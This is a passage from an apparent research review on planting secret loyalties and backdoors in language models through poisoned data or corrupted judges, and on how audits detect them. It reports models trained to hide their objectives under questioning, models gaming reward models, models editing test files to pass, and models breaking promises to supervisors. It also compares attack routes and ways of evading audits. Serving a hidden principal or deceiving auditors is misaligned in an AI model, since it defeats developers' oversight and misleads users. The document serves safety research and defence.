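The training data also included contrasting examples, in which the situation did not call for loyalty and the model answered normally. To measure their effect, the researchers trained a second 7-billion-parameter model without them.

| Test conversations | Share in which the model without contrasting examples acted on the loyalty |
| --- | --- |
| Extreme user, wants to help the politician | 77% |
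| User without extreme views | 5% |
| Extreme user, wants to act against the politician | 39% |
| Extreme user, wants to help a different politician | 19% |

This model was at least as ready to act as the others, so the loyalty did not depend on the contrasting examples. Without them, however, it seems to have learned to encourage extreme talk about the politician, whether or not the politician would benefit. That would make it of little use to its principal, since it would also encourage people to act against the politician.

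It also confused the intended politician with others, most often with those who resembled the intended one. It acted in 9 of 17 conversations about one alternative politician and in none of 11 about another. Based on the hand-checked labels, the 19% in the table should probably be closer to 13%. The models trained with contrasting examples made at most one such mistake in total. None of the judge experiments described earlier trained a model to make distinctions this fine.

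*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that contrast can produce a behaviour as well as sharpen one. Some poisoned datasets had little effect until the researchers added similar clean data, after which the model learned a hidden conditional behaviour. They suggest that when every example of a task has both the cue and the unwanted trait, the data leaves unclear whether the trait goes with the task or the cue, and that clean examples of the same task without the cue resolve this ambiguity.

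The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's work appeared without any contrast, so it is not an example of this stronger effect. But the stronger effect matters for anyone who reviews training data in parts. A developer might train a test model on one suspicious batch, see nothing wrong and approve the batch, even though it would have an effect when combined with the rest of the data.

### A loyalty is harder to teach than a fixed trigger

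For comparison, the researchers used the same method to train the 7-billion-parameter model to reply with a fixed sentence whenever the prompt contained a fixed phrase, which is an ordinary backdoor. The success rate rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. At around 1,000 examples, the model also produced the sentence for 21% of prompts without the phrase, but this fell to 1% by 16,000. The secret loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70–77%.

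The researchers plausibly attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the complexity matters, since the loyalty's cue and response were both more varied. The ratio of roughly 60 to 1 is also a poor measure of difficulty, because the larger figure includes the contrasting examples.

Still, the gap is large enough to affect how we interpret the experiments on poisoned feedback. Rando and Tramèr's secret word, for example, only had to switch off refusals. If a loyalty needs much more training than a fixed trigger when the attacker writes the answers, it probably also needs more when the attacker can only influence scores. Results on triggers would then make it look easier than it is to install a loyalty through a judge.

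### What auditors could find

A black-box audit searches for hidden behaviour using only a model's inputs and outputs. Its success depends on what the auditor already suspects, so Lamerton and Roger repeated their audits at five levels of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that the objective may be a secret loyalty.
3. The auditor also knows the situation in which the model acts, but not whom it serves.
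4. The auditor knows the politician's name, but not the situation.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level they tried five fixed methods. In one, they asked the model directly about its loyalty. In two others, they supplied the opening words of an admission and had the model continue, in one case as if in private notes. In a fourth, they dropped the chat format and let the model complete raw text. In the fifth, the model wrote the user's messages as well as its own, and so questioned itself. They collected 30 answers per method for each model and level. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty.

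| Model | Levels 1 to 3, every method | Level 4, all methods together | Level 4, best method | Level 5, all methods together | Level 5, best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 0% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 13.3% |
| 7 billion | 0% | 3.3% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| 7 billion, no contrasting examples | 0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 32 billion | 0% | 6.0% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

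The original Qwen models showed no such loyalty at any level. For the trained models, knowing the situation did not help auditors who lacked the name. Once auditors knew the name, no method exceeded 17%. Level 5 is an upper bound rather than a realistic audit, because an auditor who knew that much would only be confirming a loyalty they had already found.

The zeros are based on 450 answers per model, so the true rate at these levels is probably below 1% per answer. An answer counted as a success only if it named the politician and described both the situation and the behaviour. This strict definition makes sense because models often invent secrets when asked leading questions. But an answer that gave only the politician's name counted as a failure, and a real auditor might have followed it up. The zeros therefore mean that no answer included all three details, though some may have contained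 a useful clue.

The 17% figure is less discouraging than it looks, because it is a rate per answer and an auditor can ask more than once. If answers were independent, 20 direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model about the right politician would produce at least one revealing answer with probability

$$1-(1-0.167)^{20}\approx 0.97$$

Recognising that answer is harder. The classifier that screened the audits flagged 106 answers, but the researchers read them and rejected 35. The 7-billion-parameter model also sometimes gave answers declaring loyalty to the wrong politician. In a separate test at level 5, with 50 answers per politician, it declared loyalty to the right one 18% of the time and to each of four others 4–8% of the time. With so few answers, the margins of error overlap, so an auditor would need many more to be confident about which politician the model was loyal to.

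Direct questioning never revealed the loyalty at the levels where auditors did not know the name. At level 4, where they did, it worked in 10% of answers from the smallest and largest models and in 17% from the 7-billion-parameter one. Summaries of the paper differ on this point, and Forethought writes that direct questioning never succeeded, even when auditors knew the loyalty's broad structure. An earlier round of the project had found nothing with direct questions, but it used only ten answers per combination. At a true rate of 10%, ten answers would all miss the loyalty about a third of the time.

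The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model holds long conversations with the suspect model and another scores them. With 20 conversations per model and level, the trained and original models' scores hardly differed except at level 5. The researchers read the level 5 conversations themselves and saw the loyal behaviour in 40% of those with the smallest trained model, but in 70% of those with the smallest original model, which had no loyalty. The small original model was willing to help with many extreme requests, including ones that favoured this politician, so the behaviour is evidence of loyalty only if the model treats other politicians differently.

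That suggests auditors could test many candidates and look for one that the model treats as special. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the right politician stood out from four others on three of Petri's four relevant scores at level 5. But the auditor has to guess the situation as well as the beneficiary. For example, testing 200 possible principals in 50 possible situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 long conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical unless the auditor can first shorten the lists. Kwon and colleagues had hoped that auditors could name the likely beneficiaries. These results only partly support them, because testing the right name helped but was seldom conclusive.

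### An easier loyalty to find

Whether these were the first narrow secret loyalties built for study depends on whether one counts an example in *AuditBench*. Three months earlier, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had released this collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, based on Llama 3.3 70B. One of the 14 behaviours, which they call "Secret Loyalty", is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They built the collection to compare auditing tools, so they did not study that loyalty in the same depth.

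Their black-box audits did much better. An AI agent that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its investigations. The rate was 58% when the agent had a tool that used another model to generate many varied text openings for the suspect model to complete. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten allowed guesses was correct. Both figures are averages over all 14 behaviours, some of which, such as constant flattery, are visible in almost any conversation. Success also depended heavily on how the models had learned the behaviour, averaging only 22.2% for those that had learned it from example conversations and then had the more effective of two kinds of training against admitting to it.

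The two studies are compatible. A bias that affects ordinary policy discussions gives an auditor many chances to notice it, whereas an auditor may never play an extremist who supports the politician the model favors. The black-box results of Lamerton and Roger are therefore evidence about loyalties that rarely affect a model's behavior. A constant slant produced by a judge, as in the LASR experiment, would be easier for an audit to detect.

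### Diluted data and a model that reads it

An attacker who contributes only part of a training set would have to rely on a smaller share of poisoned examples. The researchers therefore mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between users and chatbots, and trained three more 7-billion-parameter models. They also took a random sample of conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning the conversations were as training data. They told Haiku nothing about the loyalty.

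| Poisoned share | Acted on the loyalty when the situation called for it | Did so in Petri conversations at level 5 | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0 of 20 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 20 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 3 |

The loyalty persisted after dilution, and the differences between the three activation rates are within the margin of error. The models did not act on the loyalty in at least 98.5% of the conversations in which the situation was wrong, and never acted for another politician in 100 attempts each. Fixed black-box methods at level 4 detected the loyalty in at most 3.3% of answers.

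The Petri results weaken the case that the diluted models had working loyalties. These models acted for their principal more than half the time in conversations that resembled the training data, but almost never when Petri improvised the same situation. The main models were more robust, at 40–70%, though the original models' willingness to help extremists inflates such figures. An attacker cannot count on real users to talk like the training data, so the diluted models might seldom have served their principal in practice.

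Reading the data worked better than questioning the model. A reviewer who read only the conversations with the highest rating would have found a poisoned one in every mixture. One would have been enough to start an investigation, because no developer would deliberately train an assistant on a conversation that encourages political violence. At a poisoned share of 3.125%, even a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 96% chance of containing at least one poisoned example. The monitor still has to recognise it, and the table gives figures for false alarms but not for poisoned conversations the monitor missed.

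The monitor succeeded because the poisoned conversations were blatant. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues found that a planted preference survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. They recommend also using white-box methods and auditing the finished model.

An attack through a judge would leave a different record, containing the policy's own answers and their scores. Because of the sampling limit, a behaviour as blatant as this one would have to appear in those answers. If the developer kept them, a monitor that read the highly rewarded ones might catch it.

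### How far the benchmark reaches

The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, and all belong to a family that Alibaba released in 2024. The largest was the easiest to expose at level 5, so a loyalty might be harder to hide in a more capable model. But a more capable model might learn when to avoid revealing its loyalty. Three sizes are too few to decide between these possibilities.

The researchers tested the models straight after planting the loyalty, with no safety training in between. The evidence on what further training does is mixed. Forethought cites earlier work in which hidden behaviours persisted through safety training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues planted a fixed-trigger backdoor in three coding models and then fine-tuned them on ordinary programming work. The backdoor's success rate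 fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks then left it almost unchanged. A loyalty that took far more data to teach and never reached 100% might fade more quickly than a fixed trigger, but nobody has measured this.

All the audits were black-box, although the researchers expect white-box methods, which examine a model's weights or internal activity, to work better. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used a white-box method to find conditional backdoors without knowing the trigger, including in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They did not test the loyal models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that white-box tools helped with some models, but their agent did best with black-box tools.

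The loyalty was also deliberately narrow. The models never had to work out what would help the politician, or when the risk of exposure made it better to do nothing. Lamerton is now supervising further research with Joe Kwon at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. According to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, the projects will explore how broad a loyalty researchers can build, and test white-box audits and methods of training a loyalty out. Researchers have therefore yet to show that they can install a broad loyalty, even with full control over the example answers.

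## Models that learn to please their judges

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to teach the policy each favoured behaviour, either by rewarding it or by supplying examples. But a policy might learn to pursue its judge's approval in general. It would then do whatever it believed the judge rewarded, including things it had never been rewarded for. (Here, a model "believes" a claim if it can state the claim and acts as though it were true.) Anyone who controlled the judge, or could change the policy's beliefs about it, would gain influence over a wide range of behaviour.

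The sampling limit would also matter less, because a policy that had learned from its training text that judges like praise of Britain might praise Britain unprompted. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, which studies how to contain misaligned AI, predicts that models of this kind will need little training data to change their behavior, because they mainly have to update their beliefs about what earns reward.

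### A model built to exploit reward models

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built such a model to practise auditing it, as they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to this fictional list, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to answers that tell the user to see a doctor.

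The researchers first trained the model on invented documents, such as news articles and paper abstracts, that described the errors and credited a fictional Oxford study with discovering them. After this stage the model had learned about the errors but exploited them about as often as before. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first through example answers and then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those errors. One of the 47 was a harsh penalty for admitting that such errors affect a model's answers. The training also included attempts to make the model reveal its aim, so it learned to conceal it.

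The five remaining errors served as a test. The model exploited them far more often than before, which it would have had no reason to do if it had merely acquired 47 habits. It also exploited errors that it first read about during testing. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported a new quirk of reward models, and asked about a different article. Its answers reflected the new quirk more often than they reflected similar reports about mathematicians or other groups. The original Haiku's answers showed almost no such difference.

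The same training produced much weaker effects without the invented documents. The model learned from the rewards to exploit errors and from the documents which errors existed, so an attacker could target either the rewards or the documents.

*Insider Training* left open whether a judge can teach a model discretion. In this experiment, rewards helped teach a model to deny its aim under questioning, but not to recognize when acting on that aim was too risky.

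### Four blind audits

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. An audit succeeded if the team traced the model's behaviour to its knowledge of reward-model errors and listed more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Working hours | Total researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
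| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders and supplied opening words | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Supplied opening words, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | 14+ | 70+ |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many "features" and shows which training texts activate each one most. The one researcher on Team 1 who solved the task entered a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked through almost 200 active features and found one linked to the invented documents. This was weaker evidence for white-box methods than it first appeared, because Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, without using the model, ranked one of these documents 20th. The autoencoder did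 better from other starting points, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, where the text search failed.

Team 3 had the weights but never used them. It gave the model the opening words of some private notes and had it continue them hundreds of times. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. The team had found its first invented document moments earlier, by searching for a fictional person's name that happened to recur. All three successful teams therefore relied on the training data, and only two also examined the model's internal activity. The invented documents made up 0.01% of 4.5 million text sequences, or about 450, but finding one was enough because the documents stated the secret explicitly.

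Team 4 worked the longest and identified less than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, as when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But without the training data, it had too many possible explanations. It couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour directly, whereas a team with the data could see that some behaviours never appeared in the examples. The task was possible in principle, because the model would list all 52 errors when someone asked about the Oxford study by name, but Team 4 didn't know what to ask about, like the auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment who lacked the politician's name.

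The comparison between teams is rough because their members differed, Team 4 came from outside Anthropic, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill and luck. Still, the difference between failing after 70 hours and succeeding in 1.5 hours is large.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a real model's objective may never appear in its training data. A preference hidden in a judge's instructions would be missing from that data too, which could make an audit for a tampered judge harder. The auditors would also need the judge's instructions and the scoring records.

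### A replication that kept its secret better

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used DPO on pairs of high- and low-reward answers instead of reinforcement learning. Their model also exploited errors left out of this training. A version trained only to imitate high-reward answers generalised less well. This fits Rando and Tramèr's result with their trigger, although the two experiments are too different to establish that models generalise better from feedback than from examples.

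After training against interrogation, the Llama model almost never confessed, even when the automated questioner already knew the errors. Two methods that had revealed relevant information from the Haiku version also essentially failed on Llama. On Haiku, letting the model write the user's messages had worked in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete text about the assistant had worked in 11.4%. Marks and colleagues had noted that their own concealment training was short, so the Haiku leaks are a poor guide to what a more thorough attacker could achieve.

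White-box analysis was more promising. One internal feature activated when the model exploited quite different errors, for example by adding film recommendations or needless decimal places. In the original Llama, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor might not have recognised its significance. The replication team did not run a blind audit to test this.

### Siding with the judge during ordinary training

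In both experiments, researchers deliberately trained a model to please reward models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied models from OpenAI's own training to find out whether ordinary reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they call the judge a "grader" and use the term for any automated process that scores a model's outputs, including software tests.

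As long as the judge rewards what the developer wants, a model that seeks the judge's approval behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions. The researchers therefore used invented documents to make the two conflict. They taught one copy of a model that the judge $G$ prefers some feature $f$ while another authority $D$ prefers its opposite. They taught a second copy the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers that contain the feature, the measure is

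$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The features were coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. If 90% of the first copy's programs use double quotation marks when the judge supposedly prefers them, and 30% of the second copy's do when the other authority prefers them, the gap is 60 points in the judge's favour. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the other authority's preference over the judge's. The other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

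The preferences must conflict, because otherwise the test could not show whom the model was trying to please. In early trials that described only one authority's wishes, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law preferred a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the judge more at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever authority opposed the judge. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two. The model's preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

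The researchers also set honesty against completing a task by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its work. One copy had learned from documents that the judge rewards completion while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The two copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time at the early checkpoint, and 87% and 9% of the time at the late one. The late model had already broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make the copy that believed the judge rewarded honesty break it far less often.

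Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to please the judge. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. This training raised the average gap in the judge's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another company's model. These figures cover one style feature in short Python tasks. Redwood's impression was that Kimi had absorbed the cheating less deeply. The documents also described OpenAI's judge, which may have influenced another company's model less.

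The o3 trend comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints had not gone through safety training, which might have changed the result. The documents could also have altered the models in unintended ways, though this would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a judge in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

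### From pleasing a judge to serving a principal

An insider who controlled the judge of such a model could steer the model during training, but the o3 results suggest that the model might not come to serve the insider. The judge in the documents belonged to OpenAI. As the model sided with the judge more in this run, it did not become much more inclined to follow OpenAI's leadership over users or the fictional law. When the judge and the leadership disagreed, the model increasingly sided with the judge.

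Redwood Research argues that adversaries could sway an approval-seeking model by promising it reward. Redwood considers it plausible, though quite uncertain, that this could work even without contact, if the model expected whoever ends up in power to reward those who had helped. A news article about reward models was enough to change the Haiku model's behaviour. A principal would want the model to ignore rivals who tried to sway it with rewards. Redwood suggests training models to respond only to incentives set by their developers, but this would not stop an insider who delivers rewards through the developer's own pipeline.

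The model's behaviour is harder to predict once the judge is gone because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the approval it had been seeking is then undefined. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that such a model might act as though it were still in training. The Haiku model exploited reward-model errors in ordinary chat tests, where its answers earned no reward, presumably because it kept its beliefs about what reward models score highly. Removing a corrupt judge therefore may not end the behaviour. Replacing it probably would, if the model learned what the new judge rewarded, since documents about the judge and the leadership were enough to produce the difference between the 87% and the 9%.

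A preference for a particular party can also weaken when later training rewards something else. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that included a rule to be pro-America. They used documents, example answers and finally reinforcement learning with a judge that applied the constitution. The resulting models almost always chose an American company over a foreign one, which the original model rarely did. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking other rules, either by answering disguised harmful requests or cheating on coding tasks. This often weakened the preference for America, although neither kind of training targeted it.

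One version of the constitution justified all its other rules by American interests, and the model trained on it cited those interests when explaining its choices. But the reasons given for the rules had little effect on how the models behaved after the later training. The study doesn't show how much of the original preference came from the judge, because training on documents and examples came before the judge's feedback. It also measured an open preference, with no requirement to serve America covertly.

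### What evidence would show a lasting loyalty

If a model still favoured the principal after its judge changed, that would be evidence that it was not merely trying to please the judge, but a fixed habit could also persist. The following tests would help distinguish the three explanations.

| Test | Fixed habit | Pleasing the judge | Loyalty to a principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model learns that the judge now penalises favouring the principal | Continues | Stops | Continues, or hides it |
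| The model believes that nobody is scoring it | Continues | Unclear | Continues, perhaps more openly |
| The principal could gain from an action that no judge has rewarded | No special effort | Helps only if it expects approval | Helps |

The last test is the most informative, provided the model does not offer the same help to similar people or organisations. None of the studies above ran these tests together on a model trained through a judge.

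Part of the method already exists. To validate their measure, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of gpt-oss-120b to please OpenAI's leadership. On all four coding tests, the copy's average gaps favoured the leadership over every other authority. Contrasting beliefs can therefore identify whom a model follows, at least when the auditor already has the right candidate. But the model followed stated preferences about code and did not have to work out what would benefit the leadership. The researchers also suspect that their fine-tuning taught only surface patterns.

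A loyal model might also please its judge to avoid correction. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post by the same team, calls this instrumental reward-seeking and distinguishes it from seeking approval for its own sake. The post considers seeking approval for its own sake more likely in current models, but accepts that the team's results fit both. To tell them apart, it proposes changing the model's beliefs about whether the judge has any power over the model's long-term goal. A model that wants approval for its own sake should keep seeking it from a judge it believes is powerless, while a model protecting a loyalty would no longer have a reason to.

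Redwood also describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated system. In theory, a model that cares only about its current reward would set that reward to the maximum, even if this exposed it. A refusal proves little, because the model may not believe the offer. Even if it does, it may be secretly loyal to someone, which would give it good reason to decline and wait to be deployed.

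## Attacking the judge or fine-tuning the model

A developer who wants to prevent secret loyalties has to divide effort between guarding the judge and guarding the example answers that train the policy directly. No experiment settles the best split, because nobody has installed the same loyalty by both routes. Separate studies allow a rough comparison, though most tested something simpler than a loyalty. In the table, "measured" means an experiment or a documented incident supports the entry, and "argued" means it rests on reasoning alone.

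| | Corrupting the judge | Direct fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access required | The judge's verdicts, and also the training prompts if the favoured subject rarely comes up (measured for simple biases) | Part of the training examples (measured), or a copy of the weights and a way to get the altered copy into use (argued) |
| Precision | Can tie a style to a cue, imperfectly (measured); tying a loyalty to a situation (unknown) | Can tie a loyalty to one politician and one kind of situation (measured) |
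| Dependence on what the policy already does | High (measured) | Low (measured) |
| Records left behind | Scores, the policy's own answers, and the judge's instructions or weights (argued) | Examples that may show the behaviour openly (measured) |
| Later models affected | Every model trained with the judge (argued); an accidental bias in a reward spread to later models (measured) | Models trained on the same examples or on the altered model's answers (argued) |
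| Ease of tracing the culprit | From the bias to the reward that caused it (measured once); to a person (unknown) | From the behaviour to the training data (measured); to a person (unknown) |

### The case for worrying more about the judge

The best evidence of how far the effects of a biased reward can spread comes from an accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several of the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In training, OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, but this reward also favoured answers that mentioned creatures.

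OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. The increase didn't look alarming. OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and by then GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 had the habit too, although it was never offered with the Nerdy personality.

The example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 also contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards an answer, the answer becomes an example for fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model produces more answers like it. The company therefore removed the reward and filtered the examples. It doesn't say whether a language model produced the reward, but a corrupt judge could spread a preference in the same way. An attack on the judge would then also affect the fine-tuning data, because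 the answers the judge scored highest would become the next model's training examples.

A judge could also carry a bias from one company to another. In a May 2026 essay, Banerjee argued that a secret loyalty in one company's model probably won't exist in a rival's, since one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading company. Models from different companies could therefore check each other's work. This check would be weaker if those companies rented the same judge.

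Developers plausibly watch judges less closely than training data, but nobody has measured this. In January 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote that a well-protected company would prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audit each trained model, and keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. A company could do all this and still not know which version of a judge, under which instructions, had produced a given score, unless it recorded those details as training data.

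Models that assess text can also be easy to corrupt. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites Bowers and colleagues (2026), who planted a backdoor in a constitutional classifier, a model that applies written principles to block harmful conversations. They needed only 32 poisoned examples, and the classifier lost so little robustness that testers trying to break it could have missed the change. The classifier screened conversations with a deployed model rather than helping to train one, but the two jobs are similar enough that the result is worrying.

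The records are more mixed evidence. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a monitor that read the training data detected the poisoned conversations, even though black-box audits of the finished models mostly failed. A score of 0.8 where an uncompromised judge would have given 0.7 is not, by itself, evidence of tampering. Yet scores revealed the cause in the goblin case. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

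An auditor could run the same comparison with the names of politicians or companies. However, OpenAI had the answers from training and knew which words to look for. A judge that favoured advice useful to a bank, whether or not the answer named the bank, would be much harder to catch this way.

Even an auditor who found the bias might not be able to show that anyone had planted it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if loyalties sometimes arise by accident, deliberate ones are easier to pass off as accidents too. A model that is fond of a prominent person might have picked this up in training, but a loyalty that looks designed to escape notice is harder to explain away. The post also lists deterrence as an advantage for the defender, since an attacker could lose their career and perhaps their freedom. But deterrence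 depends on the chance of being identified, and a slightly skewed judge is easier to mistake for an honest error than thousands of conversations that all help the same politician.

Whether the attacker compromised the judge or fine-tuned the model, investigators can start with the beneficiary's name. But the beneficiary may know nothing about the attack if an admirer or a foreign intelligence service acted alone.

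### What example answers can specify

The main argument for worrying about direct fine-tuning is that an attacker can write examples that show exactly what the model should do and when. Lamerton and Roger used such examples to confine a loyalty to one politician and one kind of user. A judge, by contrast, can only choose among answers the policy has already written.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) provides some evidence of how well feedback can attach a behaviour to a condition. It proposes a way to catch AI providers that train on documents they had promised not to use. The documents' owner plants marked documents, together with preference data that rewards a distinctive style whenever one of them is present. If the provider trains on this material, its model should later tend to use that style when given a marked document.

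When marked material made up 1% of the data, the test detected 67% of the unauthorised training, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Its AUROC was 0.756, meaning it would rank a case of unauthorised training above a case without it about 76% of the time. Feedback can therefore link a style to a cue, but the link was so weak that a test built to find it missed a third of the cases. An attacker would find such a link unreliable, but that should not reassure an auditor much, because the auditor would not know the cue.

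The goblins suggest that conditions set through rewards also leak. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet creature words became more common without the prompt too, and by nearly the same proportion. At first sight the figures from ChatGPT seem to contradict this. Nerdy conversations supplied 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so the number of mentions per response was higher there by a factor of

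$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

But if training raised both rates by the same proportion, most of the factor of 78 between them probably came from the prompt, which asked for playful language. In that case, the reward did little to confine the habit to its condition. A loyalty that spread beyond its condition in the same way would appear in conversations where its installer did not want it, and users might notice it, as they noticed the goblins.

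The forum post *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* comes closest to a test on an actual loyalty. It reports that AI feedback gave an already loyal model more varied ways to help its principal without making it less selective about when to help. Direct fine-tuning had created the loyalty, so the post doesn't show that a judge can install one. The post covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and one principal. Nearly all its measurements depend on another model's judgment, which the post calls probably the weakest link.

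### Getting the altered model into use

In the 2025 essay discussed earlier, Banerjee rated the plausibility of ten ways of installing a secret loyalty. The rating was "high" for AI feedback, "medium" for fine-tuning a model to respond to a trigger, and "low" for human feedback. Supplying the human feedback personally would take an attacker a prohibitive amount of work, and the paid raters are hard to corrupt because they are anonymous. Banerjee says the plausibility ratings are based on "vibes", so they are best read as one informed person's guesses.

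Fine-tuning has a middling rating mainly because the attacker would struggle to get the disloyal copy used. Replacing the company's main model with it would be difficult, and so would persuading colleagues to adopt it, since they would expect it to outperform their best existing model. Banerjee thought every such attempt would carry a high risk of discovery. Training is a smaller obstacle. Banerjee put the cost of teaching a model a very simple backdoor at about 30 dollars, and even a sophisticated loyalty that took a hundred times as much would need only about 3,000 dollars.

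An attacker who corrupts the judge doesn't have to smuggle in an altered copy of the model, because the company itself trains, approves and deploys the result. The attacker must still get the altered judge, or its altered instructions, into the approved training run. Corrupting the judge is therefore a large advantage only if colleagues stop checking the judge once it works, rather than comparing each new judge with the previous one as carefully as they compare new models. Outsiders have no good evidence of which practice is more common.

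This advantage also isn't exclusive to judges, since someone who adds examples to the official training data is working inside an approved run too. Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty they tested survived when poisoned conversations made up about 3% of a dataset, at least in conversations similar to the poisoned ones. It is therefore fairer to compare tampering with the judge to tampering with the data in the same run. In that comparison, the main advantage of tampering with the judge is that it leaves less incriminating text for reviewers to read.

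Davidson is much less confident that adoption is an obstacle. He suspects that leading companies do not yet reliably prevent someone from swapping out a widely used model. If so, the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI is probably to swap in an unaudited model that somebody has fine-tuned, or merely prompted, to be loyal. This disagreement matters more for a developer's priorities than anything in the table. At companies where he is right, preventing swaps should come before any special protection for judges. Once a company has prevented swaps, an attacker has more reason to tamper with an approved run, and the comparison between judge and data becomes important.

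### An AI researcher as the attacker's tool

Banerjee's highest rating in 2025, "very high", went to an attack in which someone directs an AI research agent to find a way to install the loyalty. In the May 2026 essay, this is the expected method. Banerjee thinks an attacker would wait until AI systems can do AI research on their own, because a model made loyal before then could not pass the loyalty on to its successors. The technical work would also probably be too hard for one researcher without a lot of help from AI.

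On this view, the choice between the judge and the training examples is a detail the AI researcher can work out. If the agent has permission to edit both, the difference in access wouldn't matter either. But the attacker has to tell the agent what to do in fairly plain language, which helps the defender because a company can monitor what its employees ask of its AI systems. A record of those instructions would exist whichever route the agent took.

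This forecast is reasonable for an attacker who wants to seize power but less convincing for one with smaller aims. An employee who wants a model to recommend a particular firm has no reason to wait for automated research, and the simple biases described in earlier sections did not require it. Monitoring would also do little against an executive who controls the monitors.

### Which loyalties would be catastrophic

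Davidson thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems are as good at AI research as human experts. He worries most about three of them:

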